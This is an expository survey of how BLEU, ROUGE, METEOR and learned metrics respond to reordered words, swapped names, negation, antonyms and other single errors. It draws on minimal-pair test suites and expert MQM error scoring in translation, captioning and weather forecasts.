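Callison-Burch and colleagues give the example of a machine translation about a prisoner who "appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". Counting punctuation marks as words, it has 18 words and ten bigram matches, so it can be cut into eight pieces without breaking a match. Those pieces can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders. One order begins "which will he was, when taken" and gets the same BLEU score as the original translation. The researchers then counted the pieces in the output of one of the best-scoring systems in a 2005 translation competition. Some sentences had more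 than 10^73 possible orders, which requires at least 55 pieces.

Translation systems are unlikely to produce most of these orders, and Callison-Burch and colleagues present the argument as a theoretical point. They add that the number of free orders shrinks as the candidate gets closer to a reference. A candidate identical to the reference has no broken bigrams, so it is a single piece with only one order.

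Reordering phrases does not change BLEU when the sentence is split only at points where its word sequence already differs from the reference. But swapping Acme and Borealis in a sentence that otherwise matches the reference exactly creates four new breaks in the matching sequence, which lowers BLEU from 1 to 0.727.

The two failures meet when a candidate words things differently around the names. Here is an accurate version of the ruling:

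> Judges ruled on Monday Acme secretly copied the patented engine design which Borealis invented nine years earlier

Neither company's name is next to any word it is next to in the reference, so none of the four bigrams containing a name match, even before the swap. Swapping the names leaves BLEU at 0.497, ROUGE-1 recall at 0.80 and ROUGE-2 recall at 0.579. METEOR also stays at 0.80, provided it doesn't pair "invented" with "developed" as synonyms. Only ROUGE-L changes, falling from 0.80 to 0.70. A swap can therefore lower BLEU by anything from zero to the full 0.273.

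### Cause and effect in translated patents

When Isozaki and colleagues studied machine translation from Japanese, which puts the verb at the end of the sentence, word-order errors were common in real output. The statistical systems of the time tended to turn "A because B" into "B because A". For the reference "he was interested in world history because he read the book", a typical output was "he read the book because he was interested in world history". This output scores 0.740 on BLEU and 1.0 on ROUGE-1.

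ROUGE-L gives a much lower score, 6/11 or 0.545, because a whole clause has moved. But it gives the same score to "because he read the book he was interested in world history", which is correct. The two candidates differ only in whether "because" moved with its clause. BLEU scores the correct one higher, at 0.813.

Isozaki and colleagues compared the metrics with human judgement on 15 systems that translated Japanese patents into English. Three experts rated 100 sentences from each system for adequacy. The table gives the rank correlation between the systems' scores on each metric and their adequacy ratings.

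| Metric | Correlation with adequacy |
|---|---|
| Unigram recall | 0.436 |
| METEOR | 0.490 |
| BLEU | 0.515 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.903 |
| Isozaki and colleagues' best metric | 0.947 |

The metrics that respond to long-distance movement did far better here, but fifteen systems is a small sample. Two of the systems used hand-written rules, which may have given them better word order but wording further from the reference. On translation between European languages, where word order differs less, the new metric was only about as good as the older ones.

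The new metric numbers the words of the reference and lists those numbers in the order in which the candidate uses them. It then measures how far the list is from ascending order. One version uses the share of word pairs still in the right order, which is 21 of 55, or 0.382, for the reversed cause and effect. The version that did best squares the distance each word has moved, which gives 0.205 for the same example. It then lowers the score further if the candidate contains words that the reference lacks.

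This is a good measure of how far words have moved, but it gives the correct "because he read the book" version only 0.455 and 0.25. The sentence with the swapped company names gets 0.90 and 0.925 because 18 of its 20 words haven't moved. In a later paper, Isozaki, Kouchi and Hirao address legitimate reordering. Languages such as Japanese and German let a verb's subject and objects change places, so an acceptable translation into them can differ in word order from the reference.

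### Tests on shuffled and swapped sentences

González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Are metrics measuring what they should?*, took 5,000 photographs with five human-written captions each. For each photograph, they shuffled 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the words in one caption and used the other four as references. A metric that correctly ranked all the captions by how much they were shuffled would have a rank correlation of 1.

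When the researchers shuffled the words, BLEU-1 reached 0.03, as expected of a metric that ignores order. BLEU-4 (standard BLEU) reached 0.13, ROUGE-L 0.17 and METEOR 0.22. BLEU-2 did better, at 0.38. When the researchers replaced words at random instead, BLEU-1 reached 0.64, so its failure was specific to order.

The low figures for BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L are probably largely due to the references. Different people describe the same photograph in different words, so even the intact captions shared few long sequences with the references, and shuffling had few matches to break. Random shuffling also produces gibberish, which a reader would spot at once, so it is less dangerous than a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

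*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents a large collection of sentence pairs that use the same words in a different order. A program labelled each word by its grammatical role, or as the name of a person, place or organisation. It then rearranged words with the same label and kept the result only if a language model scored it as about as natural as the original. "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?", and flights from New York to Florida became flights from Florida to New York. Annotators corrected or rejected ungrammatical sentences, and five raters judged whether the sentences in each pair had the same meaning.

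A majority of raters judged that the meaning had changed in 67 per cent of the swapped pairs from Quora, a question-and-answer site, and in 88 per cent of those from Wikipedia. Individual raters agreed with the majority 92 per cent of the time on Quora pairs and 95 per cent on Wikipedia pairs, and took about 24 seconds per judgement, so people evidently find these differences easy to recognise.

The overlap metrics barely detected these changes in meaning. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the learned metric of that name, used several hundred of the Quora pairs to test whether metrics score pairs with the same meaning higher than pairs with different meanings. Each figure below is the chance that a random pair with the same meaning scores higher than a random pair with different meanings, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

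| | Ordinary Quora pairs | Swapped Quora pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |

The metrics can rely on differences in wording in the ordinary pairs, where questions with different meanings usually have different words. The swapped pairs nearly always contain identical words, so only the order can distinguish the questions. Part of the failure comes from comparing long questions with short ones, since a reversal affects the score less in a longer question. But averaging these scores over a test set also combines sentences of different lengths.

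## Which wrong words do the metrics miss in controlled tests?

The swapped Quora questions show how well a metric separates one group of sentence pairs from another. In a minimal-pair test, researchers instead take a good candidate, damage it with one change, such as a different word, and score both versions against the same reference. The metric passes if the damaged version scores lower, and its accuracy is the share of pairs on which it passes.

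These tests are easy to pass, because a metric only has to score the damaged version lower than the undamaged one, by any amount. BLEU passes with a score of 0.858 for the kidney warning with "take" in place of "avoid", and METEOR passes with 0.9999 for a 100-word text with two names swapped. Those candidates also matched the reference everywhere else, so replacing any word broke a match. In a real candidate, damage to a word that isn't in the reference may not change the score.

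### Nine edits to short captions

In *MUTT*, Boag, Campos and colleagues (2016) took sentences from SICK, a collection of sentence pairs based on captions of photographs and video clips. They chose pairs that differed in one of six ways, three that change the meaning and three that keep it. They also damaged the grammar of other sentences in three ways. They then scored both versions of each sentence against 5, 10 or 20 captions of the same picture or clip.

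A metric passed on a pair if it scored the original higher than a version whose edit changed the meaning or broke the grammar. If the edit kept the meaning, the two scores had to be within 15 per cent of each other. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which BLEU and METEOR passed. Boag and colleagues did not test ROUGE.

| Edit | Example of the result | BLEU, 5 references | BLEU, 20 | METEOR, 5 | METEOR, 20 |
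|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meaning changed* | | | | | |
| Subject negated | "There is no man playing a harp" | 99.1 | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| Action negated | "A jet is not flying" | 97.5 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Antonym | "long hair" for "short hair" | 76.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| *Meaning kept* | | | | | |
| Active to passive | "A potato is being cut by a man" | 7.6 | 3.8 | 23.9 | 13.0 |
| Similar phrase | "biting a doll" for "eating a doll" | 45.0 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
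| "A" and "the" exchanged | "The cat is eating food" | 21.5 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 70.8 |
| *Grammar broken* | | | | | |
| Phrase repeated | "walks at night at night" | 100 | 100 | 95.1 | 99.5 |
| Preposition dropped | "A man danced costume" | 63.5 | 87.7 | 60.6 | 84.2 |
| Phrases reordered | "Is slicing garlics a woman" | 83.0 | 94.2 | 81.2 | 92.4 |

BLEU fell after nearly every negation, but this result means little because it also fell by more than 15 per cent after nearly every correct change from active to passive. A score that drops whenever the wording changes would produce both results. ROUGE-1 also drops after both kinds of change to the potato caption. With "A man is cutting a potato" as the only reference, "A man is not cutting a potato" has an F1 score of 0.92, while the correct passive version has 0.71.

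The two criteria also overlap. The reversed kidney warning scores lower than the original on BLEU, which meets the criterion for a changed meaning, but its score of 0.858 is within 15 per cent of 1, so it would also meet the criterion for an unchanged meaning. Boag and colleagues saw this with their own simple metric, which averages numerical representations of a sentence's words and ignores their order. With five references, it scored the original above the negated-action version in 72.8 per cent of pairs, yet the two scores were within 15 per cent of each other in every pair.

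The metrics handled antonyms much worse than negation. With five references, BLEU failed on almost a quarter of the antonym pairs. On the same kind of captions, swapping "a" and "the" changed the BLEU score by more than 15 per cent in almost four out of five pairs. Some of the antonym pairs may contain a wrong word that isn't a strict opposite, because Boag and colleagues selected sentences that differed by one word and that SICK's annotators had not marked as following from each other.

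Adding references helped with antonyms, since a larger set of captions is more likely to contain the original word. It made the results for passives worse. Most of the extra captions were in the active voice, so they raised the score of the active original and left the passive version further behind.

CIDEr, a metric developed for image captions, did best on antonyms, passing on 86.2% of them with five references. Boag and colleagues think it helped that CIDEr gives rare n-grams more weight, much as Babych and Hartley's version of BLEU does.

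They also argue that such tests are more dependable than human ratings. SICK's annotators had rated how related the meanings of the two sentences in each pair were, from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (very related). Their ratings of the negated-subject pairs ranged from about 2.5 to 4.5, although every pair had the same kind of edit. On these pairs, METEOR and two other metrics correlated with each other at 0.80 or more, but with the human ratings at no more than 0.09.

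This is weak evidence against human judges. The instructions deliberately left "related" vague, and a sentence about a man playing a harp is closely related to its negation, so one annotator could reasonably give the pair a 2 and another a 5. Rating relatedness is also a different task from checking whether a caption is true. The metrics may agree with each other only because they respond to the same changes in wording.

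### One error in an otherwise good translation

Captions are short and simple. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built a larger test, *DEMETR*, from news and encyclopedia-style sentences of 15 to 25 words, 100 from each of ten languages. They translated the sentences into English, mostly with Google Translate, and repaired or replaced any translation that contained a critical error. Each translation was therefore good but worded differently from its single human reference. They then introduced one error at a time, using rules, suggestions from a language model and manual editing, and checked the results by hand. This gave about 31,000 examples covering 35 kinds of edit.

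Karpinska and colleagues graded most of the edits by severity. A reader can easily recover the meaning after a minor error, such as a misspelling. A major error loses some detail, for instance by translating "church" as "building". A critical error removes crucial information or adds false information that the reader can't recognise as false. These are the percentages of pairs on which six of the 14 metrics passed:

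| | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 72.49 | 83.43 | 80.29 |
| METEOR | 58.97 | 79.69 | 82.95 |
| ROUGE-2 | 47.10 | 80.99 | 76.91 |
| BERTScore | 98.50 | 96.22 | 98.11 |
| COMET | 93.46 | 92.96 | 96.24 |
| BLEURT | 97.98 | 95.63 | 98.78 |

BLEU scores did not fall for about one in five critical errors, and ROUGE-2 scores did not fall for almost one in four. Both metrics did slightly worse on critical errors than on major ones. Scores from each of the five learned metrics that use a reference fell for more than 95% of the critical errors.

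The averages hide large differences between kinds of critical error. When the edit replaced a word with its opposite, such as "pleasure" for "pain", BLEU passed the test on only 65.4% of pairs, METEOR on 68.9% and ROUGE-2 on 57.7%. All three passed on more than 90% of pairs when the edit made the sentence negative, and on at least 93% when it added a misleading word, such as "Power plants look their best" for "Plants look their best".

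METEOR's 99.0% result for added words means that its score fell for almost all of the 1,000 sentences. But the drops were so small that the average score for the translations with added words was not significantly lower than the average for the originals. Someone comparing two systems by their average METEOR scores could easily miss an error in every sentence.

The learned metrics have a similar weakness, although they rank the pairs much better. Karpinska and colleagues measured how far each score fell, compared with how far it fell when the whole translation was missing:

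sensitivity = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − score of an empty text)

BERTScore passed the test on 98.9% of the wrong numbers, but it deducted an average of 0.044 for them, compared with 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case. The pattern was similar across the learned metrics, which deducted between 0.0038 and 0.07 for a wrong number and between 0.086 and 0.72 for repeating the last word four times.

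COMET passed the test on 80.4% of the wrong numbers, compared with 89.0% for BLEU. A version of COMET that compares the translation with the source sentence instead of a reference passed on 53.2%, little better than chance. This version also passed on only 61.9% of the pairs in which "he" replaced "she" or the reverse. So a learned metric isn't necessarily more reliable for every kind of error. Some later tests have been harder for these metrics than this one.

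### How a score can fail to fall

Both of these tests count a tie as a failure when the edit changes the meaning, and ties are common. In one of Karpinska and colleagues' examples, the reference describes Italian words as pronounced "exactly how they are written", and the candidate has "exactly as they are spelled". "Spelled" does not occur in the reference, so no n-gram that contains it can match. Changing it to "misspelled" makes the sentence absurd but does not change the BLEU or ROUGE score. Callison-Burch and colleagues illustrated the same effect with "black" and "helicopters".

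The exact condition depends on the metric:

- **BLEU, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L:** Replacing one word with another is free if neither of them occurs in any reference.
- **ROUGE-2:** The replacement is also free if the old word does occur in the reference, provided that neither of the bigrams containing it matched and the new word creates no match.
- **METEOR:** The replacement is free if METEOR could not pair either word with anything in the reference. If it had paired the old word as a synonym, the score falls.

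Unsmoothed BLEU also gives both versions the same score, zero, when neither shares a 4-gram with a reference. If the reference contains the wrong word but not the right one, the error raises the score.

One edit in *DEMETR* leaves a single word in the original language, such as the Polish "produkowane" instead of "manufactured". A Polish or Chinese word will hardly ever match an English reference, so this edit can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but will hardly ever raise it. BLEU failed on 26.9% of these pairs, and nearly all of those failures must have been ties, where the score stayed the same. About a quarter of the replaced words had therefore not matched the reference before the edit.

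An antonym also replaces one word with another, so ties probably explain most of the 34.6% of antonyms that BLEU failed on too. ROUGE-2 failed more often, on 42.3%, as expected from its looser condition for a tie. The metric chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, passed on 83.8%. A word that doesn't match as a whole often still shares some letters with the reference, so replacing it usually changes the score.

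Names and numbers are different because there is often only one usual way to write them. If the candidate has the right name, the reference probably has it too, and a wrong name breaks a match. BLEU passed on 90.5% of the wrong names and 89.0% of the wrong numbers. Pronouns vary more, since one translator may write "she" where another repeats the name, and BLEU passed on 84.1% of the wrong ones. (That figure rests on only 113 pairs, against nearly 1,000 for antonyms.)

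Adding "not" usually lowers BLEU's precision, even if the words around it didn't match, but a weaker brevity penalty can offset this. For example, if a candidate has 18 words, its reference has 21, and "not" is inserted where it breaks no matching n-gram, the four precisions fall by a combined factor of (15/19)^(1/4), or 0.943. The brevity multiplier rises from 0.846 to 0.900, a factor of 1.063. The product is 1.002, so the false sentence scores slightly higher than the true one. This may account for some of the 8.7% of negated translations on which BLEU failed.

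With several references, a writer can even replace matching words with matching words from another reference. Callison-Burch and colleagues joined fragments from four references for the sentence about the prisoner and the American plane. The result includes "was being led to the calm as he was would take carry him". It has the same BLEU score as the real machine translation because it has as many matching n-grams of each length.

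### When the wrong version is closer to the reference

In a minimal pair, the right and wrong versions have the same wording apart from the error. Translations from two different systems rarely match that closely, and the accurate one may be worded less like the reference. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) includes many such cases among its 36,476 examples, which cover 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error or other difficulty.

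For wrong names and numbers they used three levels of difficulty. In their example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album", and the wrong version has "Garza" in place of "Madonna". At the first level, the correct version moves "however" to the front, and the wrong version is a copy of it with the wrong name. At the second level the correct version stays the same, but the wrong version copies the reference. At the third level the wrong version still copies the reference, and the correct one reads "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though". Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the scores are:

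| Level | BLEU, correct | BLEU, wrong | ROUGE-1, correct | ROUGE-1, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.719 | 0.496 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.702 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

BLEU easily passes the first level and barely passes the second. At the third level, it gives the correct sentence a score of zero because that sentence shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

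Some of the other examples are designed to disadvantage overlap metrics. In one, the reference describes part of a levee as "100 feet wide". The correct candidate converts this to "30.5 metres", while the wrong one has "100 metres" and earns credit because its number matches the reference. Amrhein and colleagues acknowledge that unit conversion was beyond the translation systems and metrics of the time.

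They report results as a correlation, τ, where a metric is right if it scores the good translation higher and wrong if it scores the two equally or the bad one higher:

τ = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong)

A metric with a given τ scored the good translation higher in (1 + τ)/2 of cases. BLEU's average τ across the various kinds of mistranslation was −0.297, so it scored the good translation higher only about 35% of the time. For the group that includes wrong names, numbers, dates and units, its average was −0.420, or 29%. BLEU did much better when the bad translation added something not in the source (87%) or left something out (72%). Amrhein and colleagues did not test ROUGE or METEOR.

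BLEU's result was even lower, −0.768 or about 12% correct, for a group of examples that require knowledge of word meanings or of the world. Random guessing would give 50%. BLEU's figure is so low mostly because it often gave both versions the same score, and a tie counts as wrong. For example, one set compares a synonym with an antonym, such as "loathed" and "loved" where the reference has "hated". Each candidate has one unmatched word in the same position, so their BLEU scores are equal.

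BLEU had the lowest overall score of the 24 metrics with full results, though Amrhein and colleagues warn against ranking metrics by that score alone. When *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) ran the examples again, BLEU's result for mistranslation was almost the same, at −0.296. In the following year's evaluation, described in *ACES* (2023), only a random baseline scored lower overall than BLEU. Moghe (2024), in *Segment-level Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, extended the work to 47 metrics and found that many, whatever their design, tended to favour overlap with the reference.

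### Wrong nouns in image captions

The FOIL dataset tests single wrong words on a much larger scale. Its makers swapped one noun in captions of photographs for a similar but incorrect one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". *CLIPScore* (2021) used one pair of captions for each of 32,000 images to test how often metrics score the true caption higher than the altered one, with other people's captions of the same image as references. The BLEU figures here come from *Polos* (2024), which followed the same procedure.

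| | One reference | Four references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 66.5% | 82.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| METEOR | 78.8% | 85.4% |
| CIDEr | 82.5% | 90.6% |

With one reference, BLEU's accuracy is close to the 65.4% it achieves on antonyms in translations. This makes sense if most failures are ties, since two people describing the same photograph often choose different nouns. With more references, it is more likely that at least one uses the same noun, such as "motorcycle".

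The percentages depend on the set-up. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation* (2023) also used FOIL with one reference, but reports only 54.6% for ROUGE and 70.1% for METEOR. CIDEr was higher there, at 85.7%, so the test was not simply stricter. On longer video descriptions with one false noun phrase, ROUGE passed 56.7% of the tests and METEOR 72.9%. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) again reports CIDEr about 10 points ahead of the other rule-based metrics. Weighting words by rarity, as CIDEr does, seems to help when the wrong word is a noun.

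In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) measured how much scores dropped over a whole test set. They treated one human caption for each of 5,000 photographs as the output of an imaginary system and used four other captions as references. In each test they made the same change throughout the set, and in all but one they did this by replacing the chosen words with a meaningless placeholder.

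| Change | Share of all words | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.200 | 0.244 | 0.474 |
| "Woman" becomes "man" | 0.54% | 0.196 | 0.242 | 0.470 |
| "People" lost | 0.61% | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.470 |
| "A" lost | 16.7% | 0.092 | 0.200 | 0.348 |
| Random content words lost | 16.7% | 0.136 | 0.196 | 0.417 |

An imaginary system that calls every woman a man loses about 0.003 on BLEU and METEOR and 0.004 on ROUGE-L. All three metrics pass the test because their scores fall, but Caglayan and colleagues point out that developers could easily overlook drops this small.

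The last two rows are more surprising. "A" is far more common than "people", so losing it was bound to lower the scores more in total. But losing "a" also lowered BLEU and ROUGE-L more than losing the same number of content words did. Almost every caption contains "a", so n-grams containing it often match. Many of the content words matched nothing, so losing them didn't lower the scores. METEOR, however, fell slightly more for the content words.

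Caglayan and colleagues also searched for a single sentence that would score well as the caption for every item in a test set. On 670 video clips with up to 41 reference captions each, "A man is playing" scored 0.306 on BLEU and 0.597 on ROUGE-L, while the best system at the time scored 0.479 and 0.715. This approach worked less well on photographs with five references each. The sentence they found, about a pizza on a table, scored 0.091 on BLEU, against 0.344 for a strong captioning system.

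### Accuracy by type of error

Across these tests, the overlap metrics do best when the error adds a word and worst when it replaces one word with another. The table lists the percentage of pairs in which the correct version scored higher. The translations with one reference come from *DEMETR*, the captions with five references from *MUTT*, and the captions with one reference from FOIL. The last row is from *ACES*, where the wrong version's wording was often closer to the reference than the correct version's. ROUGE means ROUGE-2 for translations and ROUGE-L for captions.

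| Error | Texts | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject negated | captions, 5 references | 99.1 | 97.0 | – |
| Action negated | captions, 5 references | 97.5 | 96.0 | – |
| Misleading word added | translations, 1 reference | 93.0 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| Sentence negated | translations, 1 reference | 91.3 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| Wrong name | translations, 1 reference | 90.5 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| Wrong number | translations, 1 reference | 89.0 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
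| Pronoun of the wrong gender | translations, 1 reference | 84.1 | 83.2 | 72.6 |
| Antonym | captions, 5 references | 76.4 | 80.9 | – |
| Wrong noun | captions, 1 reference | 66.5 | 78.8 | 71.7 |
| Antonym | translations, 1 reference | 65.4 | 68.9 | 57.7 |
| Mistranslation of any kind | translations, correct version often reworded | 35 | – | – |

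## How do human experts score the same small errors?

A metric passes a minimal-pair test if its score falls at all. Whether the drop is large enough depends on how many points a competent person would deduct for the same error. For translation, the most detailed evidence of this comes from MQM, a scheme in which annotators mark individual errors.

### Five points for a major error

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators check English-to-German and Chinese-to-English news translations against the source, with the whole document in view. The translators highlighted each error, named its type and graded its severity. Each error then added points to the score of its segment, which was usually a sentence:

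| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major: a real error of translation or grammar | 5 |
| Minor: a smaller imperfection | 1 |
| Minor, in punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Neutral: a matter of taste | 0 |
| Segment too garbled to mark | 25 |

A perfect segment scores 0. The worst score is 25, because annotators marked at most the five most severe errors. Three translators marked each segment, and its final score is the average of their scores. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) still uses the weights of 5, 1 and 0.1.

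The same small change can fall into different rows. A comma that only looks odd gets a penalty of 0.1, but leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" changes the meaning and gets a penalty of 5.

Suppose the kidney warning is a translation and its source gives the same advice as the reference. An annotator following these rules would probably mark the earlier candidates like this:

| Change | Likely marking | MQM points | BLEU |
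|---|---|---|---|
| "take" for "avoid" | major | 5 | 0.858 |
| "not" added before "avoid" | major | 5 | 0.866 |
| "lower body temperature" for "raise blood pressure" | one or two major | 5 or 10 | 0.748 |
| "medecine" for "medicine" | minor | 1 | 0.858 |
| "even" left out | minor or none | 0 or 1 | 0.861 |
| "illness", "drug" and "amounts" | none | 0 | 0.541 |

The versions with "take" and "medecine" have the same BLEU score, but experts using MQM deduct five times as many points for "take". The correct paraphrase has the worst BLEU score in the table and a perfect MQM score. Experts deduct 5 points for a major error whether the segment has 20 words or 200.

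Averaging over a test set still dilutes errors, though less than it does with BLEU. If one warning in ten is reversed to say "take", the system's average rises by 0.5 points. In the English-to-German study, the best of the seven machine systems averaged 2.02 points per segment, and another 0.5 would have moved it to sixth. One reversed warning in 1,000 would add only 0.005, too little to notice in a table of averages.

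The weights are also a compromise. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with telling systems apart, not because it measured the harm that errors cause. They also dropped the "critical" level found in many versions of MQM, because its definition often depends on context and they expected annotators to apply it subjectively. That is reasonable for general news, but it means that reversed advice in a medical warning counts no more than five misspellings.

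Experts also do not treat every wrong word as serious. They graded 27 per cent of mistranslations into German as major, compared with 72 per cent of those from Chinese into English. In both language pairs, they graded accuracy errors as major far more often than fluency errors. For Chinese to English, the shares were 69 per cent and 11 per cent.

### Crowd workers put human translators last

The translations came from the 2020 WMT competition, whose judges had already scored them from 0 to 100. For Chinese to English, the judges were 115 crowd workers, who compared each translation with a human reference instead of the source text. For English to German, they were 100 researchers and translators. Freitag and colleagues mixed human translations in with the machine translations without telling the annotators which were human.

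The expert MQM annotators ranked every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's judges had ranked the three human translations into German first, fourth and tenth out of ten. For Chinese to English, they had scored one human translation and ranked it last of nine. The MQM annotators gave that translation 3.62 points and the best machine system 5.03, where a lower score is better.

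The two groups of judges ranked 16 of the 45 pairs of English-to-German systems in opposite orders. For Chinese to English, they disagreed on 18 of 36 pairs, as many as one would expect by chance. The correlation between their published scores for Chinese to English is about −0.69, largely because the crowd ranked the human translation last.

Linguists produced the German translation in tenth place by rewording an existing translation as much as they could, with synonyms and different sentence structures. The experts ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate. Overlap metrics have a similar bias because they reward familiar wording. MQM discourages this bias in annotators because they have to point to something wrong with an unusual translation if they dislike it.

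Expertise seems to account for most of the difference in ranking. A separate group of professional translators gave each segment one overall mark from 0 to 6, and their ranking of systems mostly agreed with MQM's. But on individual segments, the correlation between the professionals' two methods was only about 0.5, so a professional's overall mark may not reflect the errors in a particular sentence.

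Freitag and colleagues also checked which human judges the automatic metrics agreed with. The figures below are average system-level rank correlations between the metrics and the judges. The middle row covers BLEU, a sentence-by-sentence version of BLEU, and three other metrics that compare wording.

| | German: WMT judges | German: MQM experts | English: WMT judges | English: MQM experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
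| All metrics, machine systems only | 0.436 | 0.637 | 0.309 | 0.443 |
| BLEU and similar metrics, machine systems only | 0.467 | 0.676 | 0.514 | 0.343 |
| All metrics, human translations included | 0.387 | 0.123 | 0.426 | 0.159 |

Among machine systems, the metrics as a group agreed better with the experts than with the crowd workers. BLEU and similar metrics followed this pattern for German, but for translation into English they agreed better with the crowd, possibly because the crowd workers compared each translation with a reference, as the metrics do. With only seven or eight machine systems per language pair, none of these averages is statistically significant.

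When the human translations are included, the metrics' agreement with the experts falls to 0.123 and 0.159, well below their agreement with WMT's judges. The experts ranked the human translations clearly above the machine translations, but the metrics did not. A metric can rank a group of similar machine systems reasonably well and still fail to give a higher score to a better translation that uses different words.

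### Asking people for the penalty

MQM's points come from a fixed table. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), Sai, Dixit and colleagues asked people how much each kind of error should lower a text's score. They wrote 34 templates for editing a text, each aimed at a particular quality. One drops common words such as "the", which should make the text less fluent. Others change the text without harming it, so a good metric's score should not fall. They applied the templates to human-written references from six text-generation tasks, including turning structured data into sentences.

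Fifteen annotators trained in language processing then stated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much they would lower their score on seeing each edit. When Sai and colleagues split the annotators into two groups, the groups' penalties agreed at 0.79, so the penalties were fairly consistent. For each kind of edit, the researchers compared people and metrics by subtraction:

deviation = drop in human score − drop in metric score

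Both drops are on the same scale, so a deviation of zero means the metric deducted as much as people would. A positive deviation means it deducted too little, and a negative one means it deducted too much.

Because the edited texts started as references, the arithmetic for the kidney warning applies here without any complication from other differences in wording. Assume, for illustration, that people would deduct 8 points out of 10 for reversed advice and nothing for a correct paraphrase. The deviations would be:

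| Change | BLEU | ROUGE-L (F1) | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" added before "avoid" | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| "take" for "avoid" | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "illness", "drug" and "amounts" | −0.46 | −0.15 | −0.16 to 0 |

The choice of 8 hardly matters. If people deducted only 3 points for the reversals, all six deviations would still be positive.

In the experiment, the metrics generally did not deduct the same amounts as the human experts. In *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022) call insensitivity to negation the most severe problem that Sai and colleagues found. They ran a similar test on news articles, scoring each negated text against its original, and BLEU's average stayed between 0.81 and 0.86. They concede that the right score can't be known without human ratings.

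BLEU detected more than 90 per cent of negations in the minimal-pair tests, but these tests check only whether the score drops. A metric that deducted 0.01 for every "not" would pass them all, yet it would penalise the errors much less than human experts would.

The researchers showed the annotators each anomaly, so the penalties measure how bad people consider an error once they know about it, not whether a judge reading at normal speed would have spotted it. Training in language processing also doesn't qualify annotators to say how dangerous a wrong dose is.

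Sai and colleagues also calculated ordinary correlations between metrics and existing human ratings of qualities such as fluency, coverage and relevance. Of 271 correlations, 228 (84 per cent) were below 0.3. (The paper's own breakdown adds up to 265, which would make the share 86 per cent.) The ratings themselves are part of the reason. In the data-to-text task, for example, human scores for fluency correlated very little with human scores for how much of the data the text covered, so no single metric score can match both closely.

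*RoMe* (2022), which introduces a metric of that name, compares metrics with human judgement on texts with replaced named entities. BLEU's correlations with the human ratings were between 0.04 and 0.06, and METEOR's were 0.08 or 0.09. Replacing adjectives gave similar results, at most 0.07 for BLEU and 0.13 for METEOR. But the new metric never correlated above 0.23 on any kind of altered text, so the human ratings may have been too noisy for any metric to match closely.

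### Clear forecasts and accurate forecasts

An older experiment separates the quality of the language from that of the information. Reiter and Belz's *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009) studied computer-written wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. A typical forecast reads "SSW 16-20 gradually backing SSE then falling variable 4-8 by late evening", so one wrong number or compass point can mislead the crew.

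Their first experiment used texts that all conveyed the same information. Nine people experienced in reading such forecasts and 21 without that experience gave each text a single mark covering readability, clarity and general appropriateness. The two groups' average marks for the systems correlated at 0.874, so non-experts can evidently judge whether a forecast reads well.

In the second experiment, the information in the forecasts varied too. Fourteen new experts saw the weather data and rated each forecast for clarity and accuracy on seven-point scales. Reiter and Belz did not ask non-experts this time because they weren't confident that non-experts could judge accuracy.

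The experts rated seven kinds of forecast, six produced by computer systems and one written by professional forecasters. Five of the seven were based on the same choice of information, so Reiter and Belz also analysed those five separately. These are the correlations between the metrics' scores and the experts' average ratings. NIST is a variant of BLEU that gives rarer n-grams more weight.

| | Clarity, all seven | Accuracy, all seven | Clarity, same information | Accuracy, same information |
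|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.577 | −0.281 | 0.858 | 0.502 |
| NIST | 0.701 | −0.118 | 0.959 | 0.682 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.401 | −0.375 | 0.549 | 0.294 |

None of the correlations between the metric scores and the experts' accuracy ratings is statistically significant, and across all seven kinds of forecast they are negative. Two systems account for much of this. The experts rated the SumTime system highest for both accuracy and clarity, ahead of the professional forecasters, but it ranked fifth on BLEU. A simple template system came second for accuracy but last on every metric. It wrote phrases such as "becoming 08-13 in the mid-afternoon" where a forecaster had written "decreasing 10 or less by late afternoon".

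Four differences in accuracy remained significant after a stricter statistical test, all in SumTime's favour. SumTime had the higher BLEU score in one of these four comparisons and the higher ROUGE-2 score in none.

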